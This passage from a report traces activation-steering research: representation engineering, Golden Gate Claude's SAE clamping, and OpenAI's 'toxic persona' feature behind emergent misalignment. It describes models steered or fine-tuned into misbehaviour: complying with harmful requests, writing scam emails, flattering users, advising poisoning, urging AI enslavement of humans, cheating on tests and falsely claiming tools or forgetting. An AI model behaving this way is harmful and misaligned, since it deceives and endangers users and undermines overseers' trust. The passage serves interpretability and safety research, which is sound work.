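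2. **Activity.** They record the model's activations, by default at the last token of the template. For a process, they record every token of the model's answer, because the model has to keep lying, or keep being honest, as it writes.
3. **Linear model.** They look for the direction that best separates the recordings. They usually subtract the recordings in pairs and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They call this direction the reading vector.

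The third step, unlike the difference in means, does not require labels. The researchers can pair texts at random, without knowing which text in a pair has more of the concept, and still find the direction if the concept is the main thing that varies. The analysis does not show which end of the direction is honesty and which is dishonesty, so the researchers check a few labelled examples to find out. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough for the whole procedure.

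To read a new text, the researchers take the dot product of its activations with the reading vector, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score suggests that the concept is strongly present. A reading vector for honesty distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty more than 90% of the time on new examples. Its score also changed when a model considered whether to lie to a teacher about a grade, including at phrases where the model was only weighing the consequences. A similar indicator for immorality also scored high at the words "use the gun" in harmless contexts, so such scores can reflect what a text is about rather than what the model is inclined to do.

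The method used to find a direction matters more for steering a model than for reading its activations. Zou and colleagues compared five methods on pairs of scenarios that differ in how pleasant they are. Logistic regression, a common classifier, was the most accurate at telling the scenarios apart, but adding its direction to the activations changed the model's writing little or not at all. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", much as in activation addition, gave a direction that did influence the writing. However, removing that direction barely hurt the model's ability to tell the scenarios apart, so the model was evidently not relying on it. The difference in means did best overall. CAA uses the same calculation, but this separate group's result gives later teams a good reason to choose it without borrowing it from CAA.

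### Control and the 18.1-point gain

*Representation Engineering* offers three methods of controlling a model, in increasing order of complexity. The first adds a reading vector to the activations, as in CAA. The second runs each new input through the model with two opposite instructions and adds the difference in activations, called a contrast vector, which therefore changes with the input. The third, LoRRA, trains small extra matrices to imitate the effect of a contrast vector. LoRRA changes the model itself, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to steering.

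The headline result is on TruthfulQA, in a version where the model has to give the highest probability to the one true answer. The team used the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" to build the vectors, and included a variant of activation addition as a baseline. The percentages of correct answers for Llama 2 Chat were:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
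|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The contrast vector raised the larger model's score by 18.1 percentage points. This was the best result on the test at the time and close to that of GPT-4, a far larger model. Fixed steering vectors gained much less. The reading vector, the closest relative of CAA, gained 6.5 points, and activation addition gained 2.9. The contrast vector also needs more than three times as much computing at every use.

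Zou's team interprets the low starting scores as dishonesty, meaning that the models know the truth but repeat popular falsehoods. In support, they found that LAT could pick the true answers from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 up to 69.8% of the time, while the model's own probabilities were right only 29.9% of the time. But asking the model to rate in words how true each answer was raised its accuracy to 59.2% without reading its activations, so much of the largest model's apparent dishonesty may come from the way the standard test elicits an answer. The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from the rewording, while LAT raised its accuracy from 31.0% to between 55% and 59%, so reading the activations was much more useful there.

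Adding the same vector everywhere can also do harm. Zou's team wanted Vicuna, another open chatbot, to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It had refused only 16% of harmful requests when an automatically generated string of nonsense followed them. Adding a "harmfulness" vector raised that to 81%, but made the model turn down more innocent requests, and on plain prompts it followed only 86% of them, compared with 94% before. The researchers then tried a conditional rule. If $R$ is the activation and $v$ the vector, the new activation is

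$$R' = R + \text{sign}(R^{\top}v)\,v$$

The rule pushes an activation further in whichever direction it already leans, so the model represents harmful-looking requests as more harmful and innocent-looking ones as more innocent. Refusals under the automatic attack rose to 83%, and the model followed 88% of innocent plain prompts. Both figures were slightly higher than with simple addition. The team also removed concepts by subtracting the part of $R$ that lies along $v$.

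### Emotion vectors in 2023

The emotion experiments by Zou's team matter for the later history because Anthropic published its own study of emotion vectors in 2026. The team chose six emotions from psychology (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios. Each scenario describes something that happens to "you" and is meant to provoke one of the emotions without naming it.

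They fed the scenarios to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and plotted its activations. The scenarios were mixed together in early layers but formed a separate cluster for each emotion in later layers. Scenarios that combined two emotions, such as happiness and sadness, formed clusters of their own. The team then used LAT to find a reading vector for each emotion and added these vectors to the layers where reading worked best.

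The steered chatbot's tone changed to match, and sometimes its behavior did too. The unsteered model complied with none of 500 harmful requests. It still complied with none when steered with the sadness vector, but it complied with all of them when steered with the happiness vector. The sadness result rules out the simplest objection, that any strong disturbance would break the model's safety training, but it does not show why happiness had this effect. Zou's team points to psychological studies in which people in a good mood comply more readily. Alternatively, the vector may carry a general eagerness to please along with cheerfulness, since cheerful text in the training data often comes from someone agreeing.

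The researchers claim that the model represents emotions, including its own apparent ones, and that these representations affect its behavior. They don't claim that it feels anything. They had in mind the first release of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose neurotic and passive-aggressive replies made news in early 2023. With emotion vectors, they could produce similar outbursts in Llama 2, including the aggressive emojis.

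### Against activation addition, and against circuits

Zou and colleagues cite the work on activation addition, including the forum posts that led to it, and describe it as taking a difference between activations on individual texts. They also cite three of Rimsky's 2023 forum posts as a similar approach to sycophancy and red-teaming (searching a model for bad behaviour). The December version of the CAA paper cites RepE. The three groups were reading one another's work in 2023, so it is hard to trace any later use of the difference in means to just one of them.

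"Representation Engineering" (RepE) claims two advances over activation addition. It combines steering with reading, so researchers can check a direction by both methods, and it adds methods that train the model's representations. Both claims are fair, but a reading vector steers a model in much the same way as a CAA vector, and the name "representation engineering" describes a research programme more than a technique.

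Turner's team and Zou's also both tried to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Changing the tower's location was already a standard exercise in research on editing models' knowledge, so both teams could have taken it from there rather than one borrowing it from the other.

Representation engineering differs more sharply from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by tracing its individual parts and the connections between them, called circuits. Chris Olah and other researchers now at Anthropic did much of the best-known work in this field, and Zou's team cites several of their papers. The team calls mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and its own approach top-down. It takes this distinction from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought through connections between particular neurons and another through patterns of activity across populations of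 neurons.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" gives several arguments for starting with a network's high-level representations rather than its neurons and circuits. Tracing circuits takes so much manual work that it had succeeded mainly for small, well-defined abilities. Some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain if their abilities depend on precise chains of connections. Even a complete account in terms of neurons might not be useful, just as a list of chemical reactions is a poor guide to an animal's behaviour. The paper recommends pursuing both approaches until they meet.

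These arguments are stronger against circuits than against the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic was already developing. Autoencoders are also a bottom-up method, but researchers can add a feature's direction to a model's activations just as they would add a reading vector. The main difference is that in RepE they name the concept before finding its direction, whereas with an autoencoder they name it afterwards.

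RepE is a much clearer case of outside work than CAA. Its 21 authors listed affiliations with the Center for AI Safety, seven American universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models. None listed Anthropic or OpenAI, but like Turner's team, they drew on both companies' publications. Their survey of earlier work includes OpenAI's 2017 sentiment neuron and Anthropic's research on superposition.

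## Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's interpretability team trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. In May 2024 Anthropic used one of the resulting features to make a version of Claude that brought almost every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### A feature for the bridge

Templeton and colleagues published their paper on 21 May 2024. They had trained SAEs of three sizes, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as

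$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activity, which is never negative. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to use only a few features at a time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million working features.

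The researchers did not specify which concepts the SAE should learn, so to find a feature for a given concept, they usually typed a short prompt and checked which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one they labelled with the bridge's name. The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of other bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

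To test the label, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clear match). Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were on text about similar bridges and other tourist sights, among other things. When the team gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature was more active on average than any other feature. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

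The "Golden Gate Bridge" label fits only the feature's strongest activations. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a researcher from another SAE team points out that, by Opus's ratings, the typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The researcher estimated from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations. This is a serious problem for using features as alarms, since an alarm built on the "code error" feature would keep going off on correct code. It matters less for steering, which pushes a feature far above its usual range, and the researcher accepts that the feature does correspond to the bridge at very high levels.

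### Turning features up and down

Templeton and colleagues clamped features to test whether the features affected what Sonnet wrote. They set each one to a multiple of the highest activation it had reached on the SAE's training data. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Other features had equally specific effects:

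- With a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.
- A user claimed to have coined the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old. With a "sycophantic praise" feature at five times its maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius.
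- Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send money. With a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, it asked the recipient for a million dollars.
- With a feature connected with AI assistants at minus two times its maximum, the model answered the question "Who are you?" by saying it was a person.

The team usually had to push a feature outside its natural range to get interesting results. They suspected that related features are normally active together, so pushing only one takes more force. At around a hundred times a feature's natural maximum, the output turned to nonsense, such as a single repeated token. Steering with SAE features therefore has the same practical weakness as activation addition, because someone has to find a strength that changes the behaviour without making the text incoherent.

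### The public demonstration

Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. Visitors to the Claude website could click a small bridge logo to chat with it. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Simon Willison reports asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

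In the announcement, Anthropic stressed that the demonstration used neither a hidden prompt telling Claude to play a bridge nor fine-tuning. It described the technique as a precise change to the model's internal activations. The same is true of activation addition and CAA, but the announcement mentions neither these methods nor any other earlier steering work, though it links to the research paper, which does. People who first encountered steering through the chatbot could easily have concluded that Anthropic had invented it.

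### Where the idea came from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's team had been changing the values of SAE features for at least seven months before Golden Gate Claude. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely.

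In that paper, Bricken and colleagues changed a feature's value mainly to check what the feature meant. They wanted their description of when a feature was active to agree with their description of its effect on later computation. Because they had trained the SAE only to reproduce activations, without using the model's output, a feature's effect on the output was separate evidence about its meaning. When they held a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, at a high value, the model wrote base64 text. Doing the same with a feature for Arabic script made it write in Arabic. They also listed changing a network's behaviour in predictable ways among the things a good dictionary would make possible.

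Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of informal notes, included a study by Jack Lindsey of how strongly dictionary features influence a model's behaviour. Lindsey later led the steering experiments on Sonnet, so the team had a continuous line of work on intervening on features. Concluding that the team worked independently of outside research requires this kind of positive evidence.

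The dates weaken that evidence. The forum post on activation addition appeared five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, had given feedback on the post. So the Anthropic team had its own reason for changing feature values, but it was not the first to steer a language model by changing its activations. OpenAI's sentiment neuron was older than either project.

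The SAEs also drew on work from both inside and outside Anthropic. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on language models and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, shortly before Anthropic published its own SAE work. They built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, which had responded to Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this research as an independent investigation of the same approach and describe their own SAE as similar to Sharkey's. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the design of the Sonnet SAEs as almost identical to what both Anthropic and the commentator's own team had used eight months earlier, apart from the much larger number of features.

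### Clamping compared with activation addition

Clamping sounds like a different operation from adding a vector, but the two are nearly the same. Templeton and colleagues begin by splitting the activation into the SAE's approximation and whatever the approximation misses:

$$x = \hat{x} + e(x)$$

They then set the chosen feature's activity to a fixed value $c$. Inside $\hat{x}$, the term $f_i(x)\,d_i$ becomes $c\,d_i$, and nothing else changes. They put $e(x)$ back untouched. This matters because dropping what the approximation misses would disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with the bridge. The new activation is

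$$x' = \hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i + c\,d_i + e(x) = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

When the feature is inactive, $f_i(x)$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $x + c\,d_i$, which is activation addition with the decoder vector as the steering vector and $c$ as the coefficient. When the feature is already active, clamping adds a little less of the decoder vector.

Suppose the bridge feature's highest recorded activity is 2, so ten times the maximum is 20. The table compares clamping the feature to 20 with adding $20d$ to every token.

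| Token | Activity before steering | Clamping adds | Total after clamping | Total after adding $20d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My" | 0 | $20d$ | 20 | 20 |
| "trip" | 0 | $20d$ | 20 | 20 |
| "Francisco" | 0.5 | $19.5d$ | 20 | 20.5 |
| "Bridge" | 2 | $18d$ | 20 | 22 |

Clamping sets a feature to the same level at every token, while adding a fixed vector preserves the feature's normal variation. The difference is small when the clamp is ten times the feature's recorded maximum $m$. If the feature's normal activity never exceeds $m$, clamping always adds between $9m$ and $10m$. Golden Gate Claude would probably have behaved much the same if Anthropic had added a fixed vector at every token.

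The two operations differ more at lower settings. Clamping a feature to $2m$, twice its maximum, adds $2m$ where the feature is inactive but only $m$ where it is at its peak. Clamping it to zero removes the feature wherever it is active and leaves all other activations unchanged. Subtracting a fixed vector cannot do this, because it would also change the tokens on which the feature was inactive.

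The Anthropic team applied the clamp at every token, including the user's words. In activation addition, Turner's team had usually changed only the first few tokens of the prompt, while CAA changes every token after the prompt. Golden Gate Claude is therefore closer to CAA in where it intervenes, though all three methods act on the residual stream at a single layer.

The main difference between Golden Gate Claude and the outside methods is that $d$ comes from an SAE instead of contrasting texts. But picking out a feature often involved contrasting texts too. When one prompt could not isolate a concept, Templeton and colleagues wrote several prompts that expressed it and others that did not, then kept the features that were active on all of the first set and none of the second. For insecure code, they trained a simple classifier on examples of safe and vulnerable programs. The contrast selected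 an existing direction instead of creating a new one and needed only a handful of examples, but the researchers still had to decide what to look for.

The team could steer with a feature only if the SAE's dictionary contained it. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. With difference in means, researchers can instead compute a vector for any concept they can illustrate with examples.

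### The debts that the paper acknowledges

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge earlier steering research several times. In their summary of key results, they describe their steering as extending earlier work that used other methods. When they introduce clamping, they write that it builds on a long history of changing activations to test causal theories, and on other approaches to steering. They name no steering paper there, but refer readers to their survey of related work. They refer to the survey again before comparing SAE features with simpler vectors, where they note that many others had steered models without dictionary learning.

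The survey lists Kenneth Li's inference-time intervention, activation addition and CAA as examples of activation steering, and mentions RepE as a source of related ideas. Like Turner's team, it traces activation steering back to image generators. It also credits other papers with using dictionary features to change a model's activations. Alex Tamkin and two co-authors published one of these papers in October 2023, and Tamkin also co-wrote both of Anthropic's SAE papers.

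By May 2024, researchers outside Anthropic were also steering models with learned features. According to *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a forum post about similar experiments, Samuel Marks and colleagues had corrected a classifier's behaviour by removing gender-related features. A team at Google DeepMind had used SAEs to study steering vectors, including one for weddings, the topic Turner's team had tested most thoroughly.

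By this report's definitions, the references to activation addition and CAA are background citations. The sentence about building on other approaches makes them slightly stronger, because it appears where the researchers explain their method, but it is still a general acknowledgement. The appendix describing the clamping procedure step by step cites no earlier steering method.

Templeton and colleagues name two differences between their work and earlier steering. An SAE finds its directions without supervision, whereas people who make steering vectors usually choose the target behaviour beforehand, and Sonnet is much larger than the models in most steering experiments. The first difference is substantial because it lets researchers find concepts they would not have thought to look for. In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible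 for a transformer with the word still in its input. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply, and clamping it to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. The researchers write that they might not have predicted this feature's role.

Golden Gate Claude's method was not new, but its result was, because the model was larger. Until then, people could doubt whether steering would work on a commercial model of Sonnet's size, and outside researchers had no way to find out.

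### Seven concepts

The team also ran a small comparison between its features and simpler steering vectors. It chose seven concepts for which feature steering worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. For each concept, it computed a difference-in-means vector from those same examples, using the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text. If the original search had used only examples of the concept, the researchers wrote contrasting ones. They then adjusted each vector's strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing happened.

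For two concepts, awareness of gender bias and agreement with the user, the simple vectors steered about as well as the features. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the features steered usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that lay furthest along each simple vector's direction, but they could not tell from them what any of the vectors represented.

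The result is weak evidence about which method is better. The team included only concepts for which features were already known to work, so a simple vector could match a feature but never beat one. The simple vectors were also built from only one or two examples on each side, and with so few, accidental differences between the texts end up in the vector. CAA avoids this problem by averaging over hundreds of questions. In effect, the Anthropic team compared its features with something close to activation addition and did not test CAA, the stronger outside method.

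Templeton and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison qualitative and say they did not search steering strengths systematically, although they felt convinced they had not missed anything interesting. They also write that people usually have more than a few examples, in which case simpler methods may work as well as features or better. They think features are valuable for steering mainly because they reveal concepts nobody thought to specify.

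An SAE also takes far more compute to train than a single steering vector. The researchers answer that it only has to be trained once per model, after which finding a feature for a new concept takes little compute. That is a reasonable argument for a company that will study the same model many times, but it is much less persuasive for someone who wants to change one behaviour, because a CAA vector for a small model takes only minutes to make.

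### Who did the steering

According to the unusually detailed list of contributions in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Lindsey led the steering experiments, built the interface for them with help from colleagues, and ran the comparison with simple vectors. Andy Jones extended Anthropic's software so that researchers could record activations and inject changed ones. Tamkin and Monte MacDiarmid contributed examples of steering. Olah wrote the introduction and the survey of related work. Olah had read at least one of the outside steering papers before it was published, which may explain why the survey covers them so fully.

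MacDiarmid had also worked on activation addition before joining Anthropic. There, MacDiarmid helped find the safety-related features, introduced the use of Claude to write prompt sets for finding them, and explored trained classifiers for the same purpose. So the team that steered Sonnet included someone with first-hand experience of an outside method. But the contributions list does not credit MacDiarmid with designing the steering procedure, and the team had already used clamping in an October 2023 paper that MacDiarmid did not co-author.

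Another possible link is Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who suggested in 2023 that Turner's team try steering a model into revealing a secret. A year later, Hume was among the researchers who found Sonnet's safety-related features, and the experiment on the "forgotten" word follows much the same plan. The resemblance is suggestive, but getting a model to disclose something is an obvious test for anyone interested in deception, and the list does not record who thought of the experiment. If Hume did bring the idea to it, the idea originally came from Anthropic.

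Cunningham is the clearest example of someone bringing outside knowledge to Anthropic, but that knowledge was about SAEs rather than steering. Cunningham's outside paper had already trained SAEs on the residual stream, while Anthropic's 2023 paper had used MLP activations. At Anthropic, Cunningham tested, with Adly Templeton's help, whether SAEs would work on Sonnet's residual stream before the team committed to that approach. This helped steering indirectly, because a direction learned from the residual stream can be added directly back into it.

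### Criticism in May 2024

On the day the paper appeared, Stephen Casper acknowledged its brilliant experiments in the forum post *EIS XIII* (2024) but complained that it relied on hand-picked demonstrations. Two weeks earlier, Casper had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. By Casper's count, it achieved the first three and none of the others. One unmet prediction was that Anthropic would use SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as competing methods could. Casper began to suspect that "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look careful, explained the research better than practical safety did.

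A commenter asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical use, or whether they were unimpressive because people were already steering models without SAEs. Casper replied that they were good experiments but showed no advantage. The team had looked for features that happened to be in the dictionary and then shown what they did. A harder test would be to choose a list of changes in advance and see whether SAEs could make them. Casper also objected that the team had not compared its edits with a baseline, although many other techniques could change a model's behaviour, including steering vectors and RepE.

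The last objection does not account for the seven-concept comparison, but that comparison is too informal to refute it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in a largely enthusiastic review titled *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, also wondered how far the examples were typical results and how far they were a demo. He thought Anthropic's achievement was mainly to scale up an approach that had worked on small models. Another commenter on Casper's post made a similar point in Anthropic's defence, that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests themselves, but not the one on a model of Sonnet's size.

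Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They write that they steered Sonnet to establish that features have the effects their labels predict, not to improve steering itself. This is a good answer to the complaint that steering already existed. If a feature's strongest examples are all about the bridge, and turning it up makes the model talk about the bridge, the label has passed a real test, regardless of who thought of steering first. Bricken and colleagues gave the same reason in 2023, which supports the answer.

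Golden Gate Claude is a weaker answer to the complaint about usefulness. The team also listed steering among its key results, and when Anthropic released the chatbot to the public, it said the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime and deception, and might help make models safer. But in May 2024 Anthropic had not yet shown what that hope depends on, that SAE features control a model at least as well as methods that need less compute.

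### Verdict: developed in parallel

Golden Gate Claude is best classed as a parallel development to outside steering work. Anthropic took the directions from its own SAE research, which developed alongside similar outside work, and the intervention method from a causal test the team was already using on a one-layer model. The formula is almost the same as that of activation addition, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone amplifying a feature with a known direction will end up adding a multiple of that direction.

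This conclusion would change if the forum post of May 2023 turned out to have prompted the team to start changing feature values. Olah and Hume knew of the post, and nothing in the published record rules this out. The post seems unlikely to have been decisive, since researchers had been clamping single units since at least 2017 and the SAE gave the team millions of new units to try it on. The outside papers probably had more influence on what the team did with the method once it worked on a chatbot, and MacDiarmid's presence makes that influence plausible. The paper credits those outside groups fairly, but the public announcement doesn't credit them at all.

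## OpenAI's misaligned-persona features

OpenAI's best-known steering result came from an attempt to explain something that outside researchers had discovered about one of OpenAI's own models.

### Emergent misalignment

Truthful AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Owain Evans started after leaving the University of Oxford in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), its researchers were studying how well models can describe their own tendencies. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code. Every answer contained a security flaw that was not mentioned in the text.

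The model learned to write insecure code, as the team expected. But it also rated its own alignment, meaning how well its goals fit human values, at only 40 out of 100, so the team began asking it about other things. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment and published the finding in February 2025.

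The team could not fully explain the result, but it had ruled out the idea that the training had only weakened the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than the models trained on insecure code. Outsiders could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but could not see its activations, so only OpenAI could look for the cause inside that model.

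### OpenAI's version of the experiment

OpenAI published its results on 18 June 2025. In its summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the company writes that the work builds on the study by Betley's team. Wang and colleagues reused that team's coding requests and 44 of its test prompts, such as "hey I feel bored". A second model graded the answers, and the misalignment score is the percentage it judged malicious or in favour of illegal or unethical acts.

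Wang's team then had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

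The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it any, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training drew on something already in the model. They found a clue in the written reasoning, where the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but the retrained versions sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

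### From 2.1 million features to ten

To look for such a character in GPT-4o's activations, the team trained an SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer. The team used the base model, from before GPT-4o's chatbot training, because it expected the important concepts to form while the model was learning from ordinary text. The SAE had 2.1 million features, with exactly 64 active at each token, whereas Anthropic's SAEs used a penalty to discourage features from being active.

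The team then compared GPT-4o before and after training it on bad data, an approach known as model diffing. The search had four steps.

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 test prompts and average each feature's activity over the tokens. For feature $i$, the change is $\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
2. Average this change over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and keep the 1,000 features that increased most. Each feature's number is its rank in this list.
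3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at the same moderate strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
4. Test each of the 40 at 15 strengths, choose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent, and measure misalignment again.

Ten features remained. To steer with one of them, the team added a multiple of its decoder vector to the activation at every token:

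$$x' = x + \alpha\,s\,d_i$$

Here $s$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength, which was 0.4 in step 3. If a typical activation has length 100 and the decoder vector has length 1, a strength of 0.4 adds a vector of length 40. This is the activation-addition formula with a decoder vector in place of the difference between the activations from two prompts.

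The 10% limit keeps the team from attributing misalignment to a feature if the misalignment appears only once the text is incoherent, and it allows every feature the same amount of incoherence. Even so, the steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. OpenAI compares adding a single vector to using a "blunt instrument" and says full fine-tuning can change a model more subtly.

Golden Gate Claude tested what one known feature did. Steering played a larger role in OpenAI's project, because the team used it to determine which features counted as a cause of misalignment. Without it, they would have had only a list of features that happened to become more active.

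### The toxic persona

Feature #10, which the team called the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. The table gives GPT-4o's misalignment scores when the team steered it with each of the five strongest features.

| Feature | OpenAI's label | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
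| #340 | "What not to do" | 15% |

The other five features scored between 6% and 9%, and unsteered GPT-4o scored 0%. Eight models trained on bad advice scored between 56% and 71% in the same comparison, so adding one vector raised the score nearly as much as training on thousands of bad examples.

Several kinds of evidence support the label for #10. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, including a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about shooting at mansions. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks, especially those that told the model to play an uncensored character. Its activity separated these persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team turned the feature up and offered the model one wish, the model's answer was unlimited control over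 everyone's lives.

The team also subtracted the vector from already misaligned models. This removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but left more of it in the model trained on bad legal advice. Steering in both directions is better evidence than steering in one, because adding the vector shows that it can cause misaligned answers, while subtracting it shows that the retrained models partly depend on it.

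Neither result shows that #10 is the whole explanation. On a test of factual accuracy, steering with #10 caused no errors, while the eight models trained on bad advice got 61% to 92% of the answers wrong. Steering with #31, the satire feature, did cause errors. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the full range of bad behaviour in any of the retrained models.

The team proposes that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people from fiction and internet arguments, including some who would give bad advice. When the model is trained on bad advice about cars, strengthening a villainous character is an easy way to predict the answers, but this also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, the researchers turned up feature #10 in the original model without retraining it. The model's predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on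 nearly every set of good advice. Strengthening the feature would therefore help the model during training on bad advice, as the explanation requires.

### An early warning

The change in feature #10's activity perfectly separated the aligned fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o from the misaligned ones. For the strongest features, the researchers could tell the two groups apart from a model's activations on a single prompt. However, they had fine-tuned all the models on text that GPT-4o wrote, and had used nine of those models to choose the features. Perfect separation among models trained on other kinds of data would be much stronger evidence.

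When the team instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and wrong answers written by people, #10 hardly became more active. The models gave some misaligned answers, but only as they also became incoherent, and Wang and colleagues doubt that this was the same effect.

The most useful finding for a developer is that #10 can reveal a problem before tests of the model's answers do. The team kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or about 75% of the code was bad. But #10 became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

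The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the usual test of misalignment but was more deceptive on other tests, for example by claiming to use tools it did not have.

A method that can find problems nobody has thought of is more useful than one that finds only known problems. Wang and colleagues' search relied on prompts that they knew would bring out the bad behaviour. When they repeated the ranking with only the training data, feature #10 came 58th and the three strongest sarcasm features were also in the top 75, so someone reading through the 100 highest-ranked features would have found them. The steering step still needed a test for misalignment, and the researchers do not know how well their approach would work without one.

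This kind of misalignment was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%.

### Where the steering step came from

When Wang and colleagues explain how they steer, they cite two works: the activation-addition paper by Alexander Turner's team, an outside group, and *Towards Monosemanticity* by Anthropic, a rival company.

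They go further in their survey of related work, where they write that research on steering vectors "guided our approach" to turning SAE features into interventions on the model. They name activation addition and CAA as ways of computing a vector from a few labelled examples, and credit Andy Zou and colleagues with a method that does not need labels for each example. They also cite OpenAI's own 2017 sentiment neuron as evidence that a single direction can control a general behaviour, but not as the origin of their method. This acknowledgement is much more specific than the one in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and it covers all three of the outside methods of 2023.

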